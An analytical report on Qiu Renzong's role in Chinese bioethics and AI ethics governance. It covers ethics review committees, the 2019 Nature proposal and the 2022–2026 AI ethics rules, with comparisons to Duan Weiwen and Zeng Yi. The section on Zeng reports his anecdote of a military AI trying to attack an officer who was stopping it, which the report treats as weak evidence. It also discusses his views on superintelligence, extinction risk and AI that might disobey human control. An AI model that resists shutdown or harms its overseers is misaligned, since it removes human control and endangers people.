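# Qiu Renzong's place and influence in Chinese debates on AI ethics and governance

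## Qiu Renzong's career and his route from medical ethics to AI

Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗, born about 1933) is a Chinese philosopher. Press accounts usually credit him with bringing bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, to China around 1980. Most of his work concerns hospitals, experiments on people, reproduction and genetics. He is also mentioned in discussions of how China governs artificial intelligence. China's AI rules now require a committee to approve ethically sensitive research before it begins, a practice that started in medicine.

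Two other scholars appear alongside him in those discussions. Duan Weiwen is a philosopher of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state research academy where Qiu also made his career. Zeng Yi is an AI scientist at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a separate academy. Comparing Qiu's influence with theirs requires distinguishing documented influence (authorship, committee seats, adopted text) from reputation and from similarities between his ideas and later rules.

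### Posts and recognition

Qiu has been based mainly at the Institute of Philosophy at CASS. He signed his introductory 2004 article *生命伦理学* ("Bioethics: a new discipline") as a research fellow there. It appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which gave a young academic field an official readership. By the end of 2009 he was emeritus at the institute and chaired the academic committee of the Centre for Bioethics at Peking Union Medical College, according to the news site SciDev.Net's *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist* (2010). He still gave both affiliations in 2015, when he published *理解生命伦理学* ("Understanding bioethics") in a Chinese medical ethics journal.

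*Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology* (Wang, 2019), a news item from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, names Qiu as director of the university's bioethics centre and corresponding author of that year's *Nature* article on ethics governance in China. Qiu is also linked to the bioethics institute at Renmin University of China in Beijing, though the dates and terms of that link are less clear.

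These posts were academic, in philosophy and bioethics, and Qiu's contact with the state came through advice and drafting, which began early. In *Research ethics* (Jia 2020), a round-table discussion in *National Science Review*, he recalls that scientists invited him to help draft the 863 Program, the state's 1986 plan for high technology. Some policymakers told the drafters that it was time to advance science and that ethics could wait. Qiu thought this attitude might still have some influence on officials more than thirty years later.

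Qiu gained international recognition with UNESCO's 2009 Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science, which he received in Paris on 18 December 2009 as the first winner from China. The prize committee cited his research and public advocacy. UN News' *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science* credited him with more than 20 books, nearly 280 articles, and guidelines for researchers and policymakers, and listed his subjects as life-sustaining technology, assisted reproduction, public health and cloning. Two years later he shared the Beecher Award of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, with Solomon Benatar. The prizes are good evidence of Qiu's standing in bioethics but no evidence about AI, which is not among the subjects UN News listed.

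Qiu went further at the time, telling SciDev.Net that the growth of bioethics as an institution in China had led to laws and regulations protecting the public, and that bioethicists had contributed remarkably to them. He was describing his own profession, and he did not say who had contributed what to which rules.

### What an ethics review committee does

An ethics review committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, is a body inside a hospital, university or company that reads the plan for a study and decides whether the study may begin. In Jia's round table, Qiu traces it to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. He takes two requirements from the code. Research must benefit society, with its risks kept as low and its benefits as high as possible, and participants must consent freely after the researchers have told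 them everything relevant and helped them understand it. Because researchers have an interest in their own project, scientists from outside it check both requirements, along with outside ethicists, lawyers and a representative of the lay public.

China had adopted ethics committees for medicine well before anyone there proposed them for AI. In a 2004 article, Qiu wrote that the drug regulator already required such a committee for the clinical studies behind a new medicine, and that the Ministry of Health had set up a panel of medical ethics experts in August 2000 to advise it on policy. But he told the round table that the ministry's detailed rules on ethical review had not worked in practice, in part because people with conflicts of interest avoided them. He wanted the government to revoke policies that encourage scientists only to make money.

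### How Qiu reasons about a new technology

Qiu begins by separating what a technology can do from what people should do with it. Science can answer only the first question. In the 2004 article, he explains that a patient's diagnosis and the list of possible treatments are medical matters, while the choice among them, and the question of who makes it, are ethical. The 2015 essay, which also led the first issue of the CASS applied ethics centre's newsletter, *应伦星空第一期* (Gong, 2015), extends the argument to drug trials. Even if a trial shows that a new drug is safe and effective, a particular patient should not necessarily take it. The trial may have included nobody like her, she may belong to the minority whom the drug does not help, or she may not want it.

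After identifying the ethical question, Qiu looks for arguments on each side and the assumptions behind them. He gives the example of full-body scanners at airports. Someone who says that airports should install scanners because they make airports safer is also assuming that airports should install any scanning technology that makes them safer. A critic can dispute that assumption without denying that scanners work. Qiu rules out some reasons altogether. In a 2004 article, he wrote that the claim that human cloning "cannot be stopped" is no argument for it, since plenty of immoral acts cannot be stopped either. He judges an act by whether it respects or violates ethical principles and whether its consequences harm or help people. His principles in that article are respect for persons, avoiding harm, doing good and treating people justly.

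He does not treat the principles as axioms. The 2015 essay includes a warning about hospitals that concluded from the consent rule that they should leave a dying patient untreated. Qiu thinks a rule that produces such a result needs an exception or a revision. He describes ethics as going back and forth between cases, intuitions and rules until they fit, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In 2004 he remarked that no single theory will do for every problem, just as no single cat will catch all the rats in the world.

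This is harder to apply when nobody can estimate the risk. Qiu (2001), in *高新生命技术的伦理问题* ("Ethical issues of high-tech life"), wrote that advanced technologies for intervening in the human body involve too many unknown factors for cost-benefit analysis or ordinary risk assessment, and that their effects may reach all of humanity. His main example was the transplanting of animal organs into people. Even in Britain, the supply of human organs met only half the demand, but the record of animal transplants was poor. Of six patients who received chimpanzee kidneys in 1964, five died within days and one lived for nine months. Qiu fell back on the principles, to which he here added solidarity. A committee can use them to decide what to consider, but not how much unknown danger to accept. His later work addresses this problem mostly through procedure, by calling for debate and specific rules before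 a technology spreads.

Much of the 2015 essay attacks committees that follow procedure mechanically. Some, Qiu reports, had written several hundred standard operating procedures and checked proposals against them line by line, with almost no analysis of risk against benefit. He calls this review without ethics. If an algorithm could do the job, he argues, a computer could calculate the verdict from the procedures and the study data, and no committee would be needed. In his view a review is a moral judgement, which members with different values and training reach by talking to one another. He is equally doubtful about accrediting committees the way factories are certified. He prefers the standard of the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who asks a committee to examine a study's social value, scientific validity, choice of participants, balance of risk and benefit, consent, independent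 review, respect for participants and partnership with the people concerned.

Qiu cited the Golden Rice affair as an example of poor ethics review. Researchers fed Chinese children rice genetically engineered to supply vitamin A, in a trial that a Chinese ethics committee had approved. Qiu thought the committee had probably overlooked the three facts that mattered most: the participants were children, the food was genetically modified, and the project was a collaboration with foreign scientists. In his view, the committee should have asked whether the researchers had first tested the rice in the laboratory and on adults, how they would obtain honest consent from parents who might distrust such food, and whether the results would help children in China or mainly supply data for an American argument. Qiu said the researchers deceived the parents. He also noted that the American team tested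 the rice on adults, only five of them, after the Chinese trial. The team published those results first, which gave the false impression that adults had been tested before children.

Qiu thinks ethicists should go beyond publishing papers and turn their conclusions into proposals for law or policy. He wrote that ethicists are at fault if they make no proposals, but that it is the legislators' problem if they ignore the proposals they receive. This view helps explain why he and his colleagues addressed the government so directly in 2019.

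### The animal rights dispute and the charge of foreign ideas

In 2002 Qiu published a paper arguing that China should recognise animal rights. In it he introduced Chinese readers to the concept of speciesism, the idea that favouring one's own species merely because it is one's own is a prejudice. He favoured extending rights gradually and rejected as unrealistic the abolitionist demand to end all use of animals. Zhao Nanyuan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, replied that such arguments were foreign and "anti-humanity".

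That charge contains two separate objections. One, that animal rights work against human interests, concerns the theory's content, and Qiu's gradualism partly answered it. The other, that the theory is of foreign origin, would apply to nearly everything he had done, because he had built his career on concepts that came to China from abroad. He later addressed this broader objection without naming Zhao, saying at the round table that it would be "ridiculous" to invoke China's cultural characteristics to reject international norms such as those of the Nuremberg Code.

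Qiu answers more fully in the 2015 essay, in a section on what he calls playing the culture card. He had examined a thesis that found Chinese health insurance unfair, asserted that Confucianism opposes unfairness, and concluded that the insurance system should follow Confucianism. Qiu objected that Confucian thinkers had openly defended inequality, so by the thesis's own logic the system should follow liberalism. A minister could not learn from either conclusion which policy had caused the unfairness or how to fix it. Other writers used Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel as an argument against selling organs, apparently because Chinese uses the same character for "vessel" and "organ". Qiu added that even if Confucius had spoken against organ sales, quoting him would be no substitute for an argument.

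Qiu accepted that culture influences what people believe. *Attitudes Towards the Donation of Human Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, a study of Chinese IVF patients and students, calls him an "influential bioethicist" and cites his 2007 view that embryo donation meets fewer moral obstacles in China than in Christian societies, partly because of Confucian influence. He still wanted respect for the embryo and legal safeguards for donors.

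### AI, robots and big data

Qiu's documented work is mainly in biomedicine, and his traceable remarks on computing are brief. In the 2004 article he asked whether society should let people implant chips in the brain to improve memory and process information faster. He gave this and choosing the traits of one's children as examples of questions bioethics would face, but he left the question about chips unanswered. In the 2015 passage about letting a computer deliver an ethics committee's verdict, he was criticizing committees that work like machines, and it would be a stretch to read the passage as a theory of what AI can judge. Qiu has also taken part in the Chinese discussion of big data, where he addressed digital identity. None of the texts described here sets out a position on robots.

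Qiu's most direct comments on AI come from Jia's round table, which was published in October 2020 but evidently took place in the second half of 2019, since Duan speaks there of a national ethics committee that was about to start work. When the participants discussed how China could gain a stronger voice in research ethics, Qiu said that Chinese ethicists had not studied the ethical problems of AI and other new technologies closely enough, and that a search of international conferences on AI ethics would turn up very few of them. He added, echoing a maxim of Mao Zedong's, that people who have not investigated a subject have no right to speak on it. These comments criticize his own profession and do not address what an AI system may do or who should answer for the harm it causes.

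The other remark that bears on AI is Qiu's call for "ethical thinking ahead". He meant that regulators should use ethical inquiry to write specific rules for each emerging technology before practice gets ahead of them. He was answering a question about genome editing, and his call covers AI only as one emerging technology among others. It was Duan who applied it to AI, saying that before an algorithm goes into wide use, people must know whether it is transparent and whether anyone can interpret its results.

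Zeng raised a difficulty with applying the medical model to AI. Guidelines in the life sciences, he said, govern researchers while they do experiments, whereas AI ethics has to cover the whole life of a system, including the products that reach the public. This matters for consent and review because a committee can identify and protect the participants in a clinical trial, but a widely used algorithm affects people who never enrolled in anything. Qiu did not address the point in the printed discussion. For rule-making in general, he advised regulators to hold the ethical debate first, draft a provisional standard with existing foreign guidelines in view, invite experts from abroad to criticise it, and then adopt binding rules that take account of Chinese conditions.

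## The 2019 proposal to overhaul ethics governance, and the rules that followed

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice (Zou, Li and Tao, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, 2025). By then Qiu and three colleagues had cited the scandal in *Nature* to argue that China should overhaul its supervision of biomedical research.

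### The article and its companion essay

"Reboot ethics governance in China" appeared on 9 May 2019. Its first author was Lei Ruipeng of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, who wrote it with Zhai Xiaomei of Peking Union Medical College, Zhu Wei of Fudan University and Qiu. According to Wang, whose news item for Lei's university goes through the text point by point, they made six recommendations:

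1. Government departments should write ethical norms and interim rules for gene editing, stem cells, mitochondrial transfer and similar technologies before anyone develops or applies them. Scientists and bioethicists should help.
2. A national registry should record the plan, ethics approval and staff of clinical trials in these fields, and outsiders should be able to consult it.
3. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, should supervise all gene-editing centres and fertility clinics, public and private, and their staff should train in ethics.
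4. The national academies of science and of medicine should circulate the rules, proper consent procedures and scientific news, both to research institutions and to people thinking of joining a trial.
5. Universities should teach more bioethics, and students, researchers and science journalists should all take training in it.
6. The government should combat discrimination against disabled people, whom a few Chinese scholars had classed as "dysgenic". The authors made this a condition for allowing gene editing to develop.

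The proposal also called for severe penalties and for the State Council, China's cabinet, to take over from the separate ministries, whose oversight it described as fragmented. *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation* (Cohen, 2019) reports both demands.

The proposals address two different accounts of what went wrong in Shenzhen. *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (Zhang, 2019) reports that investigators found the hospital's ethics papers had been forged. In Jia's round table, Jia said instead that the hospital's committee had approved the work without knowing enough about genome editing. An open registry might have exposed a forgery, while training would have helped only if a real committee had misjudged the case.

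AI is absent from all six recommendations and from the technologies proposed for codes of conduct. Scientific American's *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine* lists those technologies as gene editing, stem cells, mitochondrial transfer, neurotechnologies, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and xenotransplantation.

AI does appear in a companion essay, *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, which Zhai, Lei and Qiu, three of the proposal's four authors, published that summer in the American magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The essay includes "the application of artificial intelligence (AI) to medicine" among the technologies that need careful scrutiny. The three expected AI to improve diagnosis and the tracking of epidemics. They worried that predictions from data sorted by race, gender or income can carry racist or sexist assumptions, and that past behaviour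 may be a poor guide to what people do in an emergency.

The essay also argues for acting early. Gene editing may harm future generations, and its risks, like those Qiu discussed in 2001, are too uncertain to estimate, so parents cannot learn enough to give valid consent. Even if the twins never catch HIV, nobody will know whether the editing protected them. The essay therefore recommends "ethical thinking ahead" (*lunli xianxing*), which Qiu also urged at the round table, with rules that stay tentative while knowledge grows. A project would need approval from its own institution's committee and from provincial or municipal and national committees. The essay also argues that each technology needs its own rules, because generic ones cannot fit them all. It lists genome editing, stem cells, xenotransplantation, synthetic biology and nanomedicine, but not AI, as the fields for which Chinese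 bioethicists planned to draft such rules.

### From a national commission to rules for AI

The first new body was the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which covers all fields of research. A Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping approved the plan in July 2019, and the body was set up in October. According to *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* (Jia, 2019), Qiu thought the new body could reduce the fragmentation of biomedical rules across ministries, find gaps in enforcement and advise on punishments. It never became the strong central authority proposed in *Nature*. The science ministry ran its secretariat, and the genetics news site BioNews reports that it has since become an academic committee.

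In March 2022 the Party leadership and the State Council issued the 2022 Opinions, the policy on which the later rules are based. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The policy names AI, the life sciences and medicine as fields where institutions need ethics committees. It also calls for a list of high-risk activities, research on legislation and a national society for science and technology ethics.

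This was a much bigger change for AI than for medicine. Zhang cites a 2018 survey of 324 institutions in which 87.5 percent of medical institutions had ethics bodies, compared with 17.6 percent of universities, 5.4 percent of research institutes and 1 percent of companies.

The 2023 Review Measures set out procedures for implementing the policy. The text in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) requires each committee to have at least seven members, including scientific peers, people trained in ethics and law, and outsiders. Approval requires a two-thirds vote of the members present. An appendix lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Four concern biology or medicine, including clinical studies of brain implants. The other three cover systems that merge humans with machines, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion,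 and highly autonomous decision systems used in situations that put safety or health at risk.

The industry ministry and ten other bodies then published draft rules specific to AI in August 2025, and the final 2026 AI Ethics Measures followed on 3 April 2026. The draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), told organisations to set up a committee if they had the means. The final text ties this duty to the 2023 rules instead. It also makes privacy a separate heading of review and bars a service centre from conducting both the first and second reviews of the same project. The final text is less strict in one respect, because it asks applicants to assess risks from their technology's expected application, whereas the draft asked them to assess its misuse and abuse. In May the ministry began piloting the system in selected provinces,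 according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

The national society was founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, more than four years after the 2022 Opinions called for it. Its first president, Mei Hong, said it would work on norms and standards, professional advice and training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

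### How an AI project goes through review

Article 9 of the 2026 rules refers to Article 4 of the 2023 Review Measures, which requires an organisation to have an ethics committee if it works in a field such as AI and its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which contains an unofficial translation of the 2026 rules, says more broadly that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire a service centre, which local authorities or ministries may set up.

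The project leader applies before the work begins. The application describes the algorithm, the sources of data, the testing methods, the intended users and the expected risks, with a plan for emergencies. The committee then considers six matters:

- human well-being, including whether the project's benefits justify its risks;
- fairness, including the choice of training data;
- whether the system is robust and its users can intervene in its operation;
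- transparency about its purpose, logic and risks;
- records that allow someone to trace responsibility;
- privacy.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it. In most cases it checks approved projects again at least once a year, and it can suspend or stop them.

Much of this comes from medicine, including the mixed membership and the weighing of risk against benefit. The six headings do not include informed consent, one of the two requirements Qiu takes from the Nuremberg Code, but it still applies under the 2023 rules when an AI study recruits human participants. For other people affected by a system, the 2026 rules provide for disclosure, user control and privacy protection. They partly meet Zeng's objection that AI ethics must cover products as well as experiments, but they do so by departing from the medical model.

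Outside experts re-examine the three kinds of AI project on the 2023 list after the first committee has approved them. A ministry or provincial authority convenes the panel, which excludes members of the original committee and checks whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable. The second review may be unnecessary, however, for services that already have to register with the authorities or obtain their approval, such as generative AI and recommendation algorithms, if that process includes ethical requirements. The industry ministry's science and technology department presents this exception as a way to lighten the burden on companies. It could also mean that some widely used products never go before an ethics panel from outside the company.

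### How far the rules follow the 2019 proposals

A comparison of the six recommendations with the general rules gives a mixed result.

| 2019 recommendation | Later general rules |
|---|---|
| Write rules before a technology spreads | Close match in principle: the 2022 Opinions begin with "ethics first" |
| Open a national registry | Partial match: committees and high-risk projects must register, but the rules do not promise public access |
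| Have the health ministry supervise gene-editing centres and fertility clinics | No specific counterpart: ministries and provinces divide supervision |
| Have the academies circulate rules and consent procedures | No direct counterpart |
| Expand ethics training, including for journalists | Close match: the 2022 Opinions cover students, researchers, committee members and the news media |
| Combat discrimination against disabled people | General language against discrimination, with no mention of disability |

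The closest match in wording is "ethics first" in the 2022 Opinions, the same Chinese phrase (*lunli xianxing*) used in the 2019 companion essay. It had already appeared in CSET's translation of the 2021 draft. Qiu used the phrase to mean setting specific rules for each technology before work starts, while in the Opinions it means attention to ethics throughout research and development. The 2023 Review Measures then applied one procedure to every field, which Qiu and his co-authors had said would not work. The 2026 rules are closer to the essay's advice, though they concern a technology for which Qiu and his co-authors had announced no plans to draft rules.

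No official text discussed here credits Qiu or his co-authors. The 2022 Opinions name no scholars, and the industry ministry's explanation of the 2026 rules traces them to the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Review Measures and a Party meeting in July 2024. Such documents seldom name academics, so the omission is only weak evidence against influence. The closest thing to official recognition is Wang Xiaodong's (2019) report in the state newspaper China Daily, *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*, which mentions the *Nature* article alongside the planned commission. Wang does not say that one led to the other, and he quotes Zhai as saying there had "long been calls" for such a body.

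Other explanations for the match are strong. The scandal alone gave the government reason to act, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, link the "ethics first" policy to it. Several reforms were also under way before the article appeared:

- In February 2019 the National Health Commission published draft rules on new biomedical technologies, with penalties that Qiu and his co-authors later praised.
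- In March a task force of the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed a national bioethics commission under the State Council, with a hierarchy of committees below it.
- In April the legislature received draft laws on research with human genes and embryos, as Zhang (2019), in *Draft laws for ethical science handed up*, reported.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019) is the strongest evidence against any claim that the *Nature* article produced the commission. It called for such a body two months before the article, whose six recommendations do not include one. The *Recommendation* drew on a study of arrangements in the United States, Germany, Britain and Denmark. Zhai also expected the new commission to resemble American and British ones. Qiu's group did not invent tiered review either. Li Zhenzhen, an ethics specialist at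 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was advocating it in February 2019, when Zhai told China Daily that scientists had debated the idea for some time without agreeing.

The article may still have helped a reform that was already under way by adding the support of four respected scholars and drawing international attention. That is a reasonable guess for medical research, but there is less reason to think it helped with AI, which its recommendations do not cover.

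### Co-authors, committees and access

Qiu's co-authors were Lei, Zhai and Zhu. The published profiles of Lei and Zhai describe them as his colleagues without calling them his students. Lei has taught at Huazhong since 2001 and is executive director of the bioethics centre that Qiu directs. Zhai heads the centre at Peking Union Medical College whose academic committee Qiu once chaired. Both also lead the Chinese Society for Bioethics, Zhai as president and Lei as vice-president and secretary general, which gives the group its own professional network. Zhu's documented link to Qiu is their co-authorship of the article.

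Zhai has the clearest official role. In 2019 she was deputy director of the health commission's expert committee on medical ethics and a member of the World Health Organization committee on human genome editing. When the scandal broke, the health commission asked her to go to Shenzhen, but she was due at a summit in Hong Kong. She told a newspaper that AI was one reason China needed a national ethics body, but both of her committees dealt with medicine, and neither gave her a say over AI rules.

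Qiu's own influence seems to have come through personal contact. He told Cohen that he knew officials at the health commission, some at deputy-minister level, and that in many cases they had accepted his group's suggestions when drafting or revising regulations. Government think tanks had twice asked his advice on the He case. This is the most direct evidence of his influence on rule-making, but it is his own account, with no regulation named, and it concerns the health commission.

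Qiu's employer, CASS, was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Review Measures, which cover AI, but this does not show that Qiu worked on them. CASS was not among the eleven bodies behind the 2025 draft on AI.

### Qiu's 2026 criticism of committee review

In August 2026, after the disclosure of deaths in gene-editing trials, Qiu told the Chinese news magazine Caixin that the ethics committee had become a rubber stamp. He had similarly criticized committees in 2015 for ticking off procedures without weighing risk. The Chinese Academy of Sciences task force had found similar problems in 2019. Some researchers sought review only after finishing their experiments, when they wanted to publish. If one Chinese institution turned down a drug trial, its foreign sponsor could try another.

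Setting up more committees would not solve either problem. The 2023 Review Measures address the first by making it a violation to start research without approval. They also require committees to work independently, but the institution that wants the research done still provides the committee's staff, office and budget, and a committee's approval means little if it is unwilling to refuse. Deaths during a trial also raise the question of what the committee did after approval, since the Measures require it to monitor the research and allow it to stop a study that has become too dangerous.

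## Duan Weiwen and Zeng Yi: two other routes to influence

Qiu's known access to officials was through the health ministry, and his co-author Zhai sat on committees that dealt with medicine. Zeng Yi, by contrast, has sat on national bodies that advise on AI. Duan Weiwen's published biographies mention no such role, and he has worked mainly through books, state-funded research and advice to other scholars.

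### Zeng's posts and committee seats

Zeng studied computer science and made his career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he worked on AI modelled on the brain and directed the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. His main post seems to have changed in 2026. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduced him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation. By July he was a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("Zeng Yi: the risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed").

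BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on the website of Zeng's brain-inspired AI project, lists his committee seats. These bear most directly on Chinese rules:

- since 2019, a seat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance;
- since 2020, a seat on the AI committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission;
- since 2021, the chair of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ethics committee for information technology and AI.

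Responsible AI UK's profile of Zeng also lists his seat on the commission's AI committee, but such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects. The seat gives him access to the people who write the rules, but it does not show which provisions he shaped, and documents that name their drafters are better evidence of that.

### The Beijing AI Principles and the 2021 norms

The Beijing AI Principles came out on 25 May 2019, about two weeks after Qiu and his co-authors published their proposal in *Nature*. Zeng's own centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, names him as lead drafter in *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, but *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, also credits him with leading the work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release. The backers included Peking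 University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its members, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

Seven of the fifteen principles address researchers and developers, who should serve human values, control risks, reduce bias, make systems easier to explain and audit, and share the benefits widely. Three concern use, and five concern governance, including caution about applications that could greatly affect employment. The last principle encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) and of superintelligence, which would exceed human ability. Zeng's programme therefore included long-term risk four years before he spoke about extinction at the United Nations.

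One principle borrows the language of medical ethics. It calls for "informed-consent" from everyone with a stake in an AI system, and for ways to withdraw data or services when something unexpected happens. This goes further than consent in a clinical trial. The principles do not explain how a company would obtain this consent from everyone its system affects, and they contain no penalties.

Zeng's connection to the 2021 norms is less direct. He was a member of the science ministry's expert committee when it published them on 25 September 2021. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The text, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), names no drafters, so Zeng's membership does not establish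 that he helped write it. One of its stated aims is to implement in detail an earlier set of national governance principles, and the Leverhulme Centre lists Zeng as one of the main drafters of those principles.

The norms set six basic requirements: human welfare, fairness, privacy, controllability, accountability and better education in ethics. Eighteen more specific requirements cover management, research, supply and use. The provisions on control are unusually concrete. People should be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or shut a system down at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. People are ultimately responsible. However, CSET points out that the norms include no means of enforcement and no punishments. The 2023 Review Measures later introduced the binding procedures.

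### Zeng's view of extinction risk

On 18 July 2023 Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI. The other expert speaker was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng said he was giving his personal view (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023), so his remarks are not a statement of Chinese policy.

Zeng said there would be a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. In the short term, he argued, people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the systems have no understanding of life or death. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and finding one may take decades. The full text is in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace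 and security* (2023). The United Nations' meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives only the first reason and applies it to both periods, omitting much of his argument.

Zeng said that the risk exists, but he gave no probability and did not predict extinction. He also told the Security Council that current AI only seems intelligent and lacks real understanding. This is compatible with his warning, since a system can do great damage without understanding what it is doing. Because AI lacks this understanding, he wanted people to keep control of weapons and make every final decision on nuclear ones. He asked for human control that works in practice, which means not giving operators more information than they can handle. He also proposed a Security Council working group on AI, peace and security.

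Earlier that year Zeng had signed two open letters, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk. The first, issued by the Future of Life Institute in March, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The second, a single sentence issued by the Center for AI Safety in May, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could endorse the May statement without supporting a pause.

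He has since developed the long-term argument with a comparison to ants. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* reports that at Peking University in November 2025 he asked whether people who fear such a system have ever thought of protecting ants, over which they have overwhelming power. His point is that humans set a poor example of how the strong should treat the weak. This helps explain a suggestion in the 2023 briefing that people may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. The step from human conduct to machine conduct is the weakest part of the argument, because a system need not copy people even if they behave better.

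Some of his evidence for present danger is also weak. At the same event he described what he called a true military case, in which an AI system told to eliminate targets at all costs tried to attack an officer who was stopping it. The published account does not identify the country, system or date.

Zeng's remedy goes beyond human control of AI. In the China Daily interview he said that the usual method of training AI on human feedback would probably fail with a superintelligence. He thought such a system should ideally develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, and that it was better to slow down than to build it before the foundations for safety were in place. Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* presents the same idea as a move from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis", a phrase already in the Beijing AI Principles. This fits awkwardly with the 2021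 norms, which require permanent human control, because a system with its own moral views might have reasons to disobey. Zeng has not dropped that requirement. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

### Zeng's part in CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched publicly in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The British and American institutes test advanced models, but Singer and colleagues found from interviews and Chinese documents that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It is a network of existing institutions, and its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

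Zeng moved early, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, in a slide at the United Nations, he mentioned a national research network with roughly the role of a safety institute. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were then competing to become China's official institute. The body that emerged is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues name Zeng as one of four notable figures involved in building it, along with Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. MIRI places Zeng in the body's leadership.

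This role gives Zeng a platform abroad, but it is weaker evidence that he influences rules in China. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions, while the government's immediate priority was economic growth. As of mid-2025, they saw few signs that the association would take on domestic functions. Zeng's own Beijing-AISI does appear to evaluate Chinese models for safety.

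### Zeng on ethics committees for AI

Zeng responded to the 2022 Opinions within days, in an article for China Science Daily on 22 March. The English version, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, is titled *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology*. Zeng wrote that AI research lacked a clear system of ethics review at different levels, and that institutions should consider setting up committees as soon as possible to supervise high-risk applications. He considered the ethics of the life sciences a useful reference for AI, but warned that problems and governance methods differ greatly between fields.

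He doubted that low-risk AI research needed full review at that stage and suggested that a filing system might be enough. The 2023 Review Measures partly match this view, since they require a committee only where an organisation's research touches ethically sensitive areas. However, they did not adopt his filing system for low-risk research and instead require registration of committees and high-risk projects. No official text discussed here credits him, and the limited match gives little reason to think that the article shaped the rules.

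### Duan's work on technology and AI

Duan came to AI through the philosophy of science and technology. The Berggruen Institute's *Weiwen Duan*, written for his 2020–21 fellowship at the institute's China centre, describes him as a professor at the CASS Institute of Philosophy, where he headed the department in that field. He also directed CASS's research centre for science, technology and society. He took his first degree, in physics, at Central China Normal University and his master's and doctorate at Renmin University. Qiu also worked at the CASS Institute of Philosophy, but the biography names no supervisor, so it does not establish whether Duan was his student.

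Duan published *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* in 2002 and *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* in 2020. From 2017 he led a major National Social Science Fund project on the "intelligence revolution" and the growing role of technology in human life. Qiu's complaint in Jia's round table that Chinese ethicists had neglected AI therefore does not apply to Duan, who also took part in that discussion.

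Duan calls there for checking an algorithm's transparency and interpretability before it is widely used. These are separate tests, since a company could publish its code and still be unable to explain why the system rejected a particular applicant. The early check matters because a fault in a widely used algorithm can affect many people before anyone notices it. Under the less strict Beijing AI Principles, developers should improve transparency and explainability, but neither is a condition of release.

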